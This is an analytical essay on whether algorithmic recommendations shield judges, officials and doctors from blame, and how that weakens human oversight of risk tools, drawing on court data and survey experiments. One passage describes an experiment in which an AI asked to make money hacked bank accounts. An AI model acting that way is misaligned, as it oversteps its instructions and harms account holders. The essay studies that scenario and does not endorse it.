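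Another change could have inflated these results. Discussing the risk level had been optional, and the law made it compulsory, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimates how many by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient bail at that boundary was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If all judges react to the label the same way, they were already using it in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9). Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation at the high-risk threshold between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%. This range ignores the uncertainty in each estimate, and the estimates from before the law are noisy because they cover so few months.

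Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no points. Judges can easily see that such people are low risk without a label, but lenient bail still became about 15 percentage points more common for them, up from 66%.

### Blame, effort or obedience

Information alone therefore explains the Kentucky results poorly. It might explain a little, because judges could tell from the label "moderate" only that a defendant was riskier than someone at low risk. Judges who heard that the law recommended release for moderate cases may have concluded that the risk was smaller than they had thought. But the recommendation could hardly have changed their minds about people with no risk factors.

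It is less clear why following the recommendation became more attractive. Albright's wording has varied. The 2024 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* suggests that recommendations give judges "reputational cover", and the 2025 version refers to reduced liability. An undated abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website says only that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions". The court data best support this last wording, because the model assumes that reputation matters, and its results would be the same if following the recommendation spared the judge something other than reputational harm.

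Albright supports the reputational explanation with anecdotes. New York judges routinely said that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. These cases show that officials use such excuses and that critics cite the scores, but they come from outside Kentucky and cannot explain the 131,000 decisions made there.

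Officials may instead follow recommendations because it takes less effort than departing from them. After June 2011, a Kentucky judge who wanted money bail for a low- or moderate-risk defendant had to give a reason, though saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone was enough. That is very little work, but it may still matter to a judge who decides in minutes. The effect of effort is also hard to separate from that of accountability, because others can question the reason a judge gives.

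In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, different motives can lead to the same decisions. As before, the table assigns a loss of 1 to jailing a harmless defendant and a loss of 4 to releasing one who offends, and the tool recommends jail. The amounts in the middle column are invented so that each motive lowers the judge's cut-off equally.

| Judge's motive | What changes for the judge | Highest risk at which the judge releases |
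|---|---|---|
| Only the outcome matters | Nothing | 20% |
| Fear of blame | A mistaken release against the recommendation costs 5 more | 10% |
| Effort of overriding | Every override costs 0.5, even if it turns out well | 10% |
| Private regret | The judge feels losses 2.25 times as strongly as gains, compared with following the recommendation | 10% |

The last row comes from prospect theory, the psychological theory that people compare results with a reference point and mind losses more than they enjoy gains. McLaughlin and Spiess take the recommended action as the reference point. A judge who thinks this way would act as if afraid of blame even if nobody else ever heard about the case. McLaughlin and Spiess also mention experiments in which people followed a recommendation more closely if they saw it before forming their own view. Seeing it early may simply pull their own estimate toward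 it, an effect called anchoring.

Fear of blame and saved effort should predict the most different effects for defendants who are very unlikely to cause trouble. In the earlier example, a recommendation cut the judge's penalty for a visible mistake from 40 to 25. This protection is worth 2.25 units to the judge if the defendant's risk is 15%, but only 0.3 units if it is 2%. Not having to give a reason is worth the same in both cases. In Kentucky, lenient bail rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. Albright treats the rise across all scores as evidence that the penalty for errors had changed, but it fits saved effort at least as well. Both interpretations are uncertain because the size of the rise also depends on how many judges were close to changing their minds at each score.

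Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it was in a statute. A judge who believes that the legislature should set bail policy will comply without thinking about newspapers or elections. Even if the judges did want protection, much of it may have come from the legislature. Albright told McKay that some of the blame for a lenient choice may now go to the legislature, "which established the recommendation". That defence cites a law that uses a score, so a recommendation from a software company might protect a judge less.

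A better test would vary only the threat of blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), whose study Albright discusses, came close. They found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. The arrest gave judges no information about the people then appearing in court, but it reminded them that a mistaken release could hurt them. It may also have made violence seem more likely. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024), the harsher decisions departed from the risk scores. If a lenient score dependably protected judges from blame, they should have relied on it more at such a time.

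### Most judges still overrode the recommendation

Lenient bail became more attractive in Kentucky, for whatever reason, but judges still set money bail for more than half of the defendants whom the law recommended releasing without it. Adding Albright's 15 points to the earlier 31% gives a rate of release without money bail of about 46%. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, found that some judges granted such release to more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants and others to almost none. The median judge did so for 37%.

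The brief also shows that pretrial release rose far less than the change in bail decisions suggests. If judges had followed every recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%. This is compatible with Albright's larger figure because many defendants can pay bail and would have been released even if the judge had required it.

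Some of the effect also faded. The Intercept (2020), citing a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the Kentucky law took effect. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways". They may have found that the recommendation did not protect them, or they may have paid less attention to it once it was no longer new. Esthappan links the rise and fall to support for the tool within the court bureaucracy, which was strong at first and then weakened. If so, the judges were responding to pressure from their own institution. Kentucky also replaced its checklist in mid-2013, so the scores used in later decisions were not quite the same.

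Judges in Virginia often did not follow a risk tool's recommendations for leniency. The state introduced the tool in 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences whom its sentencing guidelines would have sent to prison or jail. It was meant to identify the 25% with the lowest risk, so that judges could give them probation, a community sanction or a shorter jail term instead. Stevenson and Doleac report that the share of eligible offenders who received an alternative fell from 34% to 33%. The median judge granted one to about 40% of the people for whom the tool recommended it. Some judges may have lacked suitable local programmes, but the rates were also low in many of the state's most populous counties.

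Stevenson and Doleac considered the idea that a required score could give judges "political cover" for lenient sentences. They conclude that judges still face strong pressure to look tough on crime as long as their jobs depend on elections or legislatures. Kentucky's circuit judges stand for election, and Virginia's need reappointment by the legislature. In New Jersey, where governors who supported reform appointed the judges, jail populations fell sharply after the state introduced risk assessment. But New Jersey changed much else about bail at the same time, so the drop may have little to do with how it appoints judges.

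An average can also stay the same while individual defendants' sentences change. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac's fuller study of felony sentencing, found that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. The judges were using the scores, but they also departed from the recommendations in consistent ways. As McLaughlin and Spiess describe the findings, judges resisted harsh recommendations for young defendants and lenient ones for older defendants. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, so a judge who overrides a young defendant's high score can give a respectable reason. The published version of Stevenson and Doleac's study (2024) detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

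Changes can be much larger when a rule determines the outcome. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) examines an automatic release programme for people arrested for low-level offences. Among those eligible, the rate of release without any money requirement rose by 50 percentage points, more than tripling. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, note that in the vast majority of places that use pretrial risk assessment tools, the tools only advise the judge.

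For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges mostly ignored a new sentencing tool, which they considered useless. A useless score can still protect someone who cites it, so either these judges did not feel a need for protection or they did not expect the tool to provide it. Esthappan describes earlier research on another court, where judges also ignored the scores and thought they were a way of supervising judges that made their skills less important. The parole boards that did not want a clerk with a table to take over their work had a similar complaint.

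### What judges say about their own motives

Court records cannot show what a judge was thinking, so interviews are useful. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts in 2022 and 2023, and spent 50 hours watching hearings in one of the courts. The judges feared publicity after a mistaken release. Those in one county spoke of a "newspaper rule" against making a decision today that would put them in the paper tomorrow. Judges in two of the four counties had to stand for re-election.

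One judge, whom Esthappan calls Hall, described using a score as a shield. When a victim wants the defendant locked up and the judge does not, Hall said, "sometimes we'll use it as a justification". The judge tells the victim that the court is guided by a risk assessment, and that the statute and the score determine the appropriate bail. Hall seems to have reached the decision on other grounds and then cited the score. Without the tool, the judge would have made the same decision but would have had to defend it differently. This kind of shielding would therefore not necessarily show up as a lower rate of overrides.

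Judges usually opened the hearings that Esthappan watched by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. When they departed from a score, they said they were deciding "despite" it and gave a brief reason. A judge called Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because the score came from a long criminal history. In another case, Garcia interrupted a defence lawyer who was citing a low score, and ordered detention because the charge involved a gun with an extended magazine. Garcia had told Esthappan months earlier that the tool overlooked such weapons, so this override was probably sincere, though it was also the politically safe choice.

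Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores when this helps them politically and set them aside otherwise. Hall's remark is direct evidence of that, but most of the other judges gave different reasons for using scores. Several valued scores because their time was short. A judge called Brown said the number was most useful on days when he had rushed into court without reading the file. Another considered the tool neutral, unlike the prosecution and the defence. These judges may have followed scores as often as Hall did, but for reasons other than protection. Judges may also be reluctant to admit that they avoid blame, so the interviews could understate how common it is.

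In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues (2019), which Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79% said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. Some judges may therefore follow recommendations they do not fully believe in, as one would expect if they were using them for cover. But a decision can match a recommendation by coincidence, and judges may overstate how often they comply. The Kentucky records show far more overrides than these answers suggest.

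In interviews for a case study of risk tools in American criminal justice, Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021) found that judges valued the scores largely because they turned "fundamental uncertainty" into "statistical probability". They concluded that the wish to shift blame to the software mattered much less to officials. The two motives may be hard to separate in practice, because an official who has a probability to work with feels more confident about a decision and also has something to show a critic if it goes wrong.

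Court staff sometimes adjust a tool's inputs so that the score fits what they already think. Esthappan also describes this practice, drawing on earlier studies. The score then no longer provides independent information, but anyone who sees only the file will think it supports the decision. A study that counts overrides would record that the official followed the tool.

### Immigration officers and doctors

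The effect found in immigration detention is larger than Kentucky's but more doubtful. David Hausman (2024) studied US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose officers decide whether to detain people during immigration proceedings. Albright reports that release rates fell by 50% after ICE removed release recommendations from its risk tool. Officers could no longer point to a recommendation when they released someone, so they had to take responsibility themselves. But ICE changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the fall combines the effects of both changes. ICE officers also work under superiors who set policy, unlike judges, who are meant to decide independently. They may have released fewer people because they took the removal as a sign that the agency wanted fewer releases.

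For doctors, fear of a lawsuit could play the role that fear of voters plays for elected officials. To avoid a malpractice suit, a doctor who has harmed a patient needs to show that the treatment followed accepted medical practice. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that a bad result will probably attract more scrutiny if the doctor went against an algorithm's advice. A doctor who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may also end up in court, while one who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer. These risks would lead doctors to follow advice to test more readily than their own judgement of the patient justifies.

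McLaughlin and Spiess argue that doctors have this incentive but offer no data on whether they act on it. The argument also assumes that a court would treat the algorithm's advice as evidence of good practice. That seems more likely for a tool that most hospitals use and trust than for one that few doctors have heard of. If most doctors would have rejected the advice, following it might offer no defence.

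Some clinicians do worry about overriding a warning. Albright quotes a school therapist who wondered how anyone could let a person go after "this thing" had rated the person high risk. But a tool that wrongly rates someone as low risk gives the clinician an excuse for doing nothing. If the person then comes to harm, the clinician can say that the tool gave no warning. Albright believes Kentucky's judges received the same kind of cover, but here the consequences of a wrong score would fall on a patient who needed help.

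## Does the public blame officials less when an algorithm advised them?

An algorithm's advice does not reliably reduce how much the public blames an official. In the most direct test, Americans blamed a judge for a fatal mistake at least as much when the judge had followed an algorithm as when the judge had decided alone. Other experiments did find some reduction in blame, but in two of them a human adviser reduced it just as much.

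### A judge's fatal mistake

In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) ran a survey experiment using a scenario much like Surden's bail hearing. In every version, a judge grants probation to a defendant being sentenced for repeat drunk driving, and the defendant then kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident.

In one of the seven versions, the judge decides alone. In the other six, the judge hears from a computer algorithm, an experienced probation officer, or both, and either follows advice to grant probation or overrides advice to imprison. Each respondent read one version and rated how much they blamed each actor, from 1 ("none at all") to 10 ("a great deal"). Ozer and colleagues combined two representative American samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. They had predicted that following the algorithm would reduce blame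 and overriding it would increase blame.

Respondents blamed the judge slightly more in both cases than when the judge decided alone. Blame was higher by 9% of the scale, or about 0.8 points, when the judge followed the algorithm, and by 6% when the judge overrode it. The effects of the different kinds of advice were small, ranging from 0.16 to 0.28 standard deviations, and respondents were no less likely to say they would vote for the judge. Whether the advice came from the algorithm, the probation officer or both made no significant difference. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result, so they evidently did not think of blame as a fixed amount to divide up.

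Ozer and colleagues found no significant difference in blame between judges who had a tool's advice and judges who had none, or between judges who followed the advice and judges who overrode it. The first comparison matters to a court deciding whether to adopt a tool, and the second to a judge who already has a recommendation. In their experiment, the recommendation did not shield judges from blame in either case. They tested only mistaken releases, however, and the result may not hold for a judge who jails somebody needlessly on a tool's advice.

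In March 2022 they repeated the experiment with 1,423 new respondents and three versions, in which the judge received no advice, followed the algorithm's advice or overrode it. Blame again rose in both versions with advice, but the increases were smaller and no longer statistically significant. The evidence that an algorithm brings a judge extra blame is therefore weak. There is better evidence that following the algorithm doesn't protect the judge, since this did not reduce blame in any of the three samples.

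The second study also asked respondents how much they trusted seven kinds of experts. When the judge overrode the algorithm, respondents with the most trust in experts placed about 33% more blame on the judge than those with the least. When the judge followed it, the high-trust respondents placed about 17% less blame, though this difference could have been due to chance. Most respondents did not trust experts enough to blame a judge more for overriding the algorithm than for deciding without advice. A score may therefore protect a judge from blame by some people but not others, which the average across respondents does not show.

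Following the algorithm can also look like abdicating the judge's duty to think the case through. Respondents told that the judge followed the advice were more likely to say the judge should have relied more on their own judgement, and people who said this assigned more blame. In comments, they stressed that judges must judge for themselves because "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this perception accounts for about 66% of the effect of following the algorithm, but that effect was too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. They also asked whether the judge should have relied more on their own judgement after describing the death, so people who already blamed the judge may have been readier to say yes.

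*Is it ok for politicians to use AI* reports that people in the UK and Japan are open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resist handing democratic decisions over to it. These general attitudes may not predict how people react to a particular mistake.

Ozer and colleagues advise judges to explain why an algorithm influenced them, so that they do not seem to be repeating its answer. It is unclear whether this would help. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people blamed an AI system, its developers and its users just as much whether or not the system was explainable. But this finding may not apply to judges who give reasons for their decisions, since it concerns the explainability of the system.

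### Following advice and defying it

When people can punish with real money, following advice does seem to protect a decision-maker. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025), Leib, Köbis and Soraperra had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice to be selfish or advice to be generous, written by either a person or the language model GPT-4, and the others read no advice.

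A separate group of 633 Americans then judged these choices. They learned what kind of advice the decision-maker had read and who had written it, but did not see the text. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishment, with each point spent taking three from the decision-maker. Points converted to money, so punishment cost both sides.

| Choice | No advice | After selfish advice | After generous advice |
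|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: average points spent on punishment | 5.41 | 4.34 | 6.12 |

Following selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it by about 13%. McLaughlin and Spiess similarly assume in their model that a mistake hurts the reviewer more when it goes against a recommendation. Whether the advice came from the AI or a person did not matter. Evaluators spent 4.33 points punishing people who had followed selfish advice from the AI and 4.35 points punishing those who had followed it from a person.

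Evaluators held people slightly more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI than from a human, but did not punish them more. On a scale from 0 (the decision-maker is fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is), the average rating was 35.7 for AI advice and 37.8 for human advice. Leib and colleagues suggest that the gap may have been too small for evaluators to spend money on. Evaluators also had to weigh the decision-maker against the adviser when rating responsibility, but considered only the decision-maker when choosing a punishment.

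Two differences from the experiment about the judge could explain why advice helped here. Each evaluator saw all ten combinations of advice and choice, which made the advice easy to notice and compare. The decision-makers were also private individuals facing a temptation, for whom "I was advised to do it" may be a reasonable excuse. It is a poor excuse for a judge, whose job is to decide.

Officials can also benefit from an algorithm's involvement. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It* (2022), a research summary from MIT, describes scenarios about courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare in which the outcome suggested racial bias. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed, even though they did not expect algorithms to be very accurate in these areas. A human adviser reduced responsibility by about as much.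 People may find it easier to blame a tool for a biased pattern than for one judge's decision to release one driver, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

### Working with an AI or handing it the decision

Some people work with an AI so closely that it is hard to tell who made a mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this situation, with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications together with either an AI system or another employee. In some versions, participants had to imagine being that employee. An audit then found the team responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but participants did not learn which member had caused it.

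Participants divided responsibility between the two members on sliders from 0 to 100. The human employee's share was 7 to 14 points higher when paired with an AI than with a human colleague, a difference of 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations. In one experiment, observers gave the employee 64 points when the other member was an AI and 55 when it was a colleague. The gap appeared even when participants were themselves the employee, and it was nearly as large for an error that only caused extra office work as for falsified financial information.

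Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see the AI as less free to choose, since it works within limits that others set. In the experiment that tested this, perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 of the 12 points. How much of a mind the AI seemed to have did not explain the effect. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, and all four concern bank loans.

These results resemble Elish's moral crumple zone, since the employee takes on responsibility for an error that may have been the machine's. But they cannot show whether working with an AI protects people from blame compared with working alone. The two shares must add up to 100, so an employee who had worked alone would have received all 100 points. An employee who gets 64 points beside an AI is blamed more than one with a human colleague, but may still be blamed less than one working alone. Participants also could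 not use the sliders to blame the bank or the company that built the AI.

Handing the whole task to a machine might protect people from blame better than taking its advice, because the machine then makes the error itself. In 2017 Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system when fares jumped after a competitor's bankruptcy. The public remained angry, and the head of Germany's competition authority said that companies cannot hide behind algorithms. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested that claim in a laboratory with 149 participants.

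Each participant solved ten puzzles and then decided whether to let their own answers determine another participant's pay or delegate to a substitute. The substitute was another person for half of the participants and an algorithm for the rest. The algorithm made errors as often as the people in the room did. The person whose pay was at stake could then add or deduct up to 4 euros (40 units of the experiment's currency) for each possible combination of decision and result.

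When the result was bad, participants in the algorithm group gave an average of 12.96 units to someone who had delegated and 8.53 to someone who had failed personally. In the group with a human substitute, the averages were 8.26 and 7.29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to a person, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The difference in the algorithm group was only just significant (p = 0.041) and worth only about 44 euro cents, and even the people who failed received a reward on average. Finding an effect in one group but not in the other also does not establish that the groups differ.

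People may blame an AI that acts on its own more than the person who set it to work. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants judged a case in which a user asked an AI to make money and it hacked bank accounts. They rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. But the user's instruction was harmless, so the user may have deserved less blame anyway. The experiment also had no comparison case in which the user hired a human who committed the same crime.

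Results conflict when people judge the agency instead of an individual. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) surveyed 1,098 Chinese citizens, who blamed the government less for administrative errors when an AI had made or assisted the decision. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) ran a Dutch experiment with 2,483 people, who held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by people. The studies differ in country and in type of error, and people may be less forgiving of discrimination than of an ordinary mistake.

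Dutch respondents held an agency more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside party had. An agency could therefore reduce its share of the blame by buying a tool instead of building one. A bought tool can also be harder for outsiders to check, as with Houston's teacher scores, which may further weaken the agency's accountability.

### What accounts for the different results

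The table sorts the main experiments by what the AI did and what the researchers measured.

| Study | Role of the AI | Who judged | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozer and colleagues | Advised a judge | US public | Blame; willingness to vote for the judge | No protection from following the advice |
| *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It* | Advised a biased decision-maker | Study participants | Responsibility | Less responsibility, as with human advice |
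| Leib and colleagues | Advised a private individual | US public | Costly punishment | Less if the person followed selfish advice, more if they ignored generous advice; the same for human advice |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Shared the work with an employee | Online participants | Share of responsibility | A larger human share than beside a colleague |
| Feier and colleagues | Took over the task | The person affected | Reward or deduction | More lenient after a failure |
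| Tao and colleagues | Made or assisted a government decision | Chinese citizens | Blame on the government | Less blame |
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | Produced discrimination in a public service | Dutch citizens | Responsibility of the public body | No less responsibility |

Full delegation may shift more blame than advice does, but the evidence is limited. The delegation experiment in Germany was small, and the Chinese respondents were lenient even when the AI had only assisted. Delegation could also increase the blame on an official whom people expect to decide personally, as the comments about the drunk-driving case suggest.

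The results also depend on what an experiment measures. A person can blame a judge severely and still vote for the judge, or think somebody is responsible and still decline to pay to punish them. Only the experiment about the drunk driver included a question about voting, and it found no effect. That survey result may not hold in an election, where a judge's opponent has months to talk about the case.

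People can blame an algorithm without blaming the official less. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found across three studies that people who see a mind in an AI blame it more, so a chatbot might be a more useful scapegoat for officials than a risk score. But respondents who blamed the sentencing algorithm did not blame the judge any less, so researchers need to measure blame on the official directly.

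### Why officials might still expect protection

Kentucky's judges became more lenient when the law recommended leniency, as they would if a recommendation protected them from blame. But the drunk-driving experiment suggests that the public would have blamed them just as much. The two findings may not conflict, because the judges may have had motives other than avoiding blame, such as obeying the legislature. The experiment's survey also described an algorithm designed by "computer scientists and criminal justice experts", not a recommendation written into law.

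If the judges did want protection, they may have overestimated how much an algorithm would shield them from public blame. Mistaken releases rarely become scandals, so judges have little experience of how the public would react. Some evidence suggests that people do predict such reactions badly, but by underestimating the protection an algorithm gives. In the puzzle experiment, 56% of students delegated when they could use the algorithm and 46% when they could use a person, a difference that could be due to chance. They delegated mainly when they doubted their own answers, and so made little use of the leniency they would have received for relying on the algorithm. Leib and colleagues also cite a study by Aschauer and colleagues (2023) in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers to algorithms. Neither students nor managers face voters, but these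 results give no reason to assume that officials overestimate the protection an algorithm gives them.

Officials may also expect to blame themselves. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different*, asked people to imagine being a new consultant whose report disappointed a client. Participants reported more regret if they had departed from what others in the firm usually did. Choosing an AI tool over a senior analyst also increased regret, but less so where using the AI was normal. Whether the example came from a superior or from colleagues made no significant difference. An official in an office where everyone follows the score might therefore do the same to avoid regret, even without a mistaken belief about the public.

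Researchers could test this directly by showing officials the drunk-driving story and asking them to guess how citizens had answered. They could then tell a random half of the officials the real results and see whether that half overrides more recommendations afterwards than the rest. If it does, officials had been following the recommendations partly because of a mistaken belief about the public.

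Officials who keep following recommendations after learning the results may be worried about blame from people other than the general public. Most citizens never hear about a particular bail decision, but a supervisor, an appeals court or a victim may. Hall, the judge who told Esthappan about using scores as a justification, was referring to victims in the courtroom. A supervisor or review board may also trust experts more than the average citizen does, and in the second drunk-driving study the people who penalised an override were those with high trust in experts.

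Juries are another such audience, and they might treat an agency differently from its employee. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving AI, such as lost business data, among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

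One juror had assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Moving the AI's share to the company would have raised the company's fault to 55%, but the juror lowered it to 30% and gave 25% to the victim and 45% to the user. In 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. Some of these jurors had only increased everyone's share proportionally, but in 27% of responses the victim or the user received more than that. If a public agency resembles the company and a caseworker resembles the user, an AI could protect the agency while leaving the caseworker with more blame. This is only an analogy, because the cases in Nguyen and colleagues involved no public officials.

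Researchers could test whether the audience matters by giving the same story to citizens, court administrators, members of judicial disciplinary bodies and newspaper editors. If the professionals excuse a judge who followed the score and the citizens do not, officials have good reason to want a score even though public opinion surveys find no protection. If professionals are more forgiving, field data should also show that officials who depend on superiors for promotion follow recommendations more closely than those who depend on voters, provided that their cases and instructions are similar.

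A survey also leaves out the politics that decides whether the public hears about a mistake. Every respondent learned that a pedestrian had died, that a judge had released the driver, and what advice, if any, the judge had received. Outside a survey, a journalist or political opponent has to find the case and think it worth publicising. As an invented example, suppose 100 mistaken releases that followed a low score lead to two news stories, and 100 that overrode a high score lead to ten. Even if readers blame the judge equally in every story, a mistaken release is five times as likely to make the news when the judge overrode the score. Such a departure from a score was part of the case against Milwaukee's district attorney.

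Organised critics can also repeat an accusation and leave out the facts that excuse the official, while the official's allies do the opposite. Respondents in the drunk-driving experiments read one neutral account, and the researchers kept only those who passed attention checks, about 40% of participants in the second study. Ordinary voters may never learn about the score unless someone with a motive to mention it tells them.

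Researchers could test this explanation by counting the news stories, complaints and removal campaigns that follow mistaken releases, and comparing releases that followed a recommendation with releases that overrode one. They would need to compare similar crimes, because people released against a high score may commit more serious ones. If overrides drew more coverage, but people who read the stories blamed officials equally in both cases, that would explain how officials can be right to fear overriding a score even though surveys find that following it does not protect them.

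## How does the shield weaken human oversight?

The shield weakens oversight inside the agency by giving reviewers a reason to leave wrong outputs uncorrected. It also weakens oversight from outside, because courts, journalists and affected people get an output when they should get reasons. Neither effect is inevitable. Child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania corrected many faulty scores, though mostly when an override carried little risk for them.

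### How errors drop out of the record

Reviewers who doubt an output have a reason to keep quiet when a mistake made by overriding it would harm them more than the same mistake made by following it, as in the models of reputation and blame described earlier. Overrides become rare, and managers may conclude that reviewers agree with the tool because it is accurate. Developers also stop hearing about errors, since an override is often the only record of a reviewer's doubt. If the agency later retrains the tool on its final decisions, the tool is trained on the uncorrected mistakes as if they were correct. New staff see that their colleagues almost never override the tool, which makes overriding it seem even riskier.

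Suppose a benefits office handles 1,000 cases with a tool that gets 100 of them wrong, and reviewers notice 50 of those errors. If they override all 50, the final decisions agree with the tool 95% of the time and 50 errors remain. If fear of blame cuts the overrides to 10, agreement rises to 99% and 90 errors remain. The office's figures look better even though the number of wrong decisions has nearly doubled. A manager who counted each override as one error would put the tool's error rate at 1% instead of the actual 10%.

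| Wrong outputs | What reviewers do | Agreement with the tool | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Override the 50 they notice | 95% | 50 |
| 100 | Override 10 of the 50 they notice | 99% | 90 |
| 100 | Override the 50 they notice and 60 correct outputs | 89% | 110 |
| 10 | Notice and override all 10 | 99% | 0 |

The last row has the same agreement rate as the second, but there the tool is excellent and the reviewers catch all its errors. The third row shows that overrides aren't always good, since these reviewers do more harm than if they had followed the tool every time. To tell such offices apart, somebody has to check the decisions themselves, including those where the reviewer agreed with the tool.

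An overall override rate can also hide which kinds of override have disappeared. Kentucky's judges overrode the recommendation of lenient bail in most cases, so nobody could accuse them of rubber-stamping, but those overrides were in the safe direction, toward demanding money. A court could have many such overrides and hardly any in which a judge released someone against a high score.

### Do reviewers correct the errors they can see?

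Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer to an algorithm when other evidence contradicts it. The first two had 605 and 904 participants from the general public, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Some participants read a prediction from an algorithm, and others read an equivalent one from a human expert. The researchers did not find in any of the three experiments that people followed the algorithm more than the expert.

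That result is evidence against the idea that people place special trust in machines, but it could also have occurred if participants deferred heavily to both advisers. It is also weak evidence about fear of blame, because a wrong answer in a survey puts nobody's job at risk.

The second experiment did find what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. The source of the advice made no significant difference to this effect. They had suspected that an algorithm would make it worse, because officials might treat an output that looks neutral as permission to act on a prejudice they already hold.

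Selective adherence would change who bears the remaining errors. Suppose that half of the benefits office's 100 wrong outputs concern a minority group, and that reviewers notice 25 errors in each half. If they override 20 of the noticed errors about other applicants but only 5 of those about the minority group, 30 wrong decisions remain for other applicants and 45 for the minority group. The overall agreement rate would be 97.5%, which does not show this difference.

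Selective adherence did not appear among the civil servants in the third experiment. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a predictor of risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the earlier experiments tested ordinary citizens, and civil servants may have behaved differently even without the scandal.

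Better evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from real decisions at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, uses a technical fault in the county's tool, which had given call workers a score from 1 to 20 for most calls since August 2016. The tool estimated each child's risk of being placed outside the home and of being reported to the hotline again, and displayed the highest result. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros in place of a family's history, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers could compare the score on the screen with the one the tool should have produced.

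After the tool was introduced, workers' decisions moved closer to its assessments, so the workers were not ignoring it. Yet they were less likely to follow a score that the fault had distorted. When the score was too low, they generally still sent the case for investigation. Their decisions also produced much smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities than the algorithm alone would have.

These workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had heard the call, which the tool had not used, and could look up the family's records themselves. The direction of the errors also matters, because a worker who investigates despite a low score takes the safer course. A child-welfare agency most fears a scandal over a child it ignored.

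Closing a case despite a high score is riskier for the worker. The county also required a supervisor's approval to close a case without an investigation if any child had a placement score of 18 or more. In these cases, Fogliato and colleagues found a slight tendency toward automation bias. This could be because workers were reluctant to risk an override, or because they believed that a family with such a high score needed a visit.

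Fogliato and colleagues also describe a 2012 study of Maryland courts by Bushway and colleagues, in which human errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too long, but they corrected much less for mistakes that made the recommended sentence for a violent offence too short, and became more lenient in those cases. They may have welcomed cover for leniency, or they may have thought the usual sentences too harsh.

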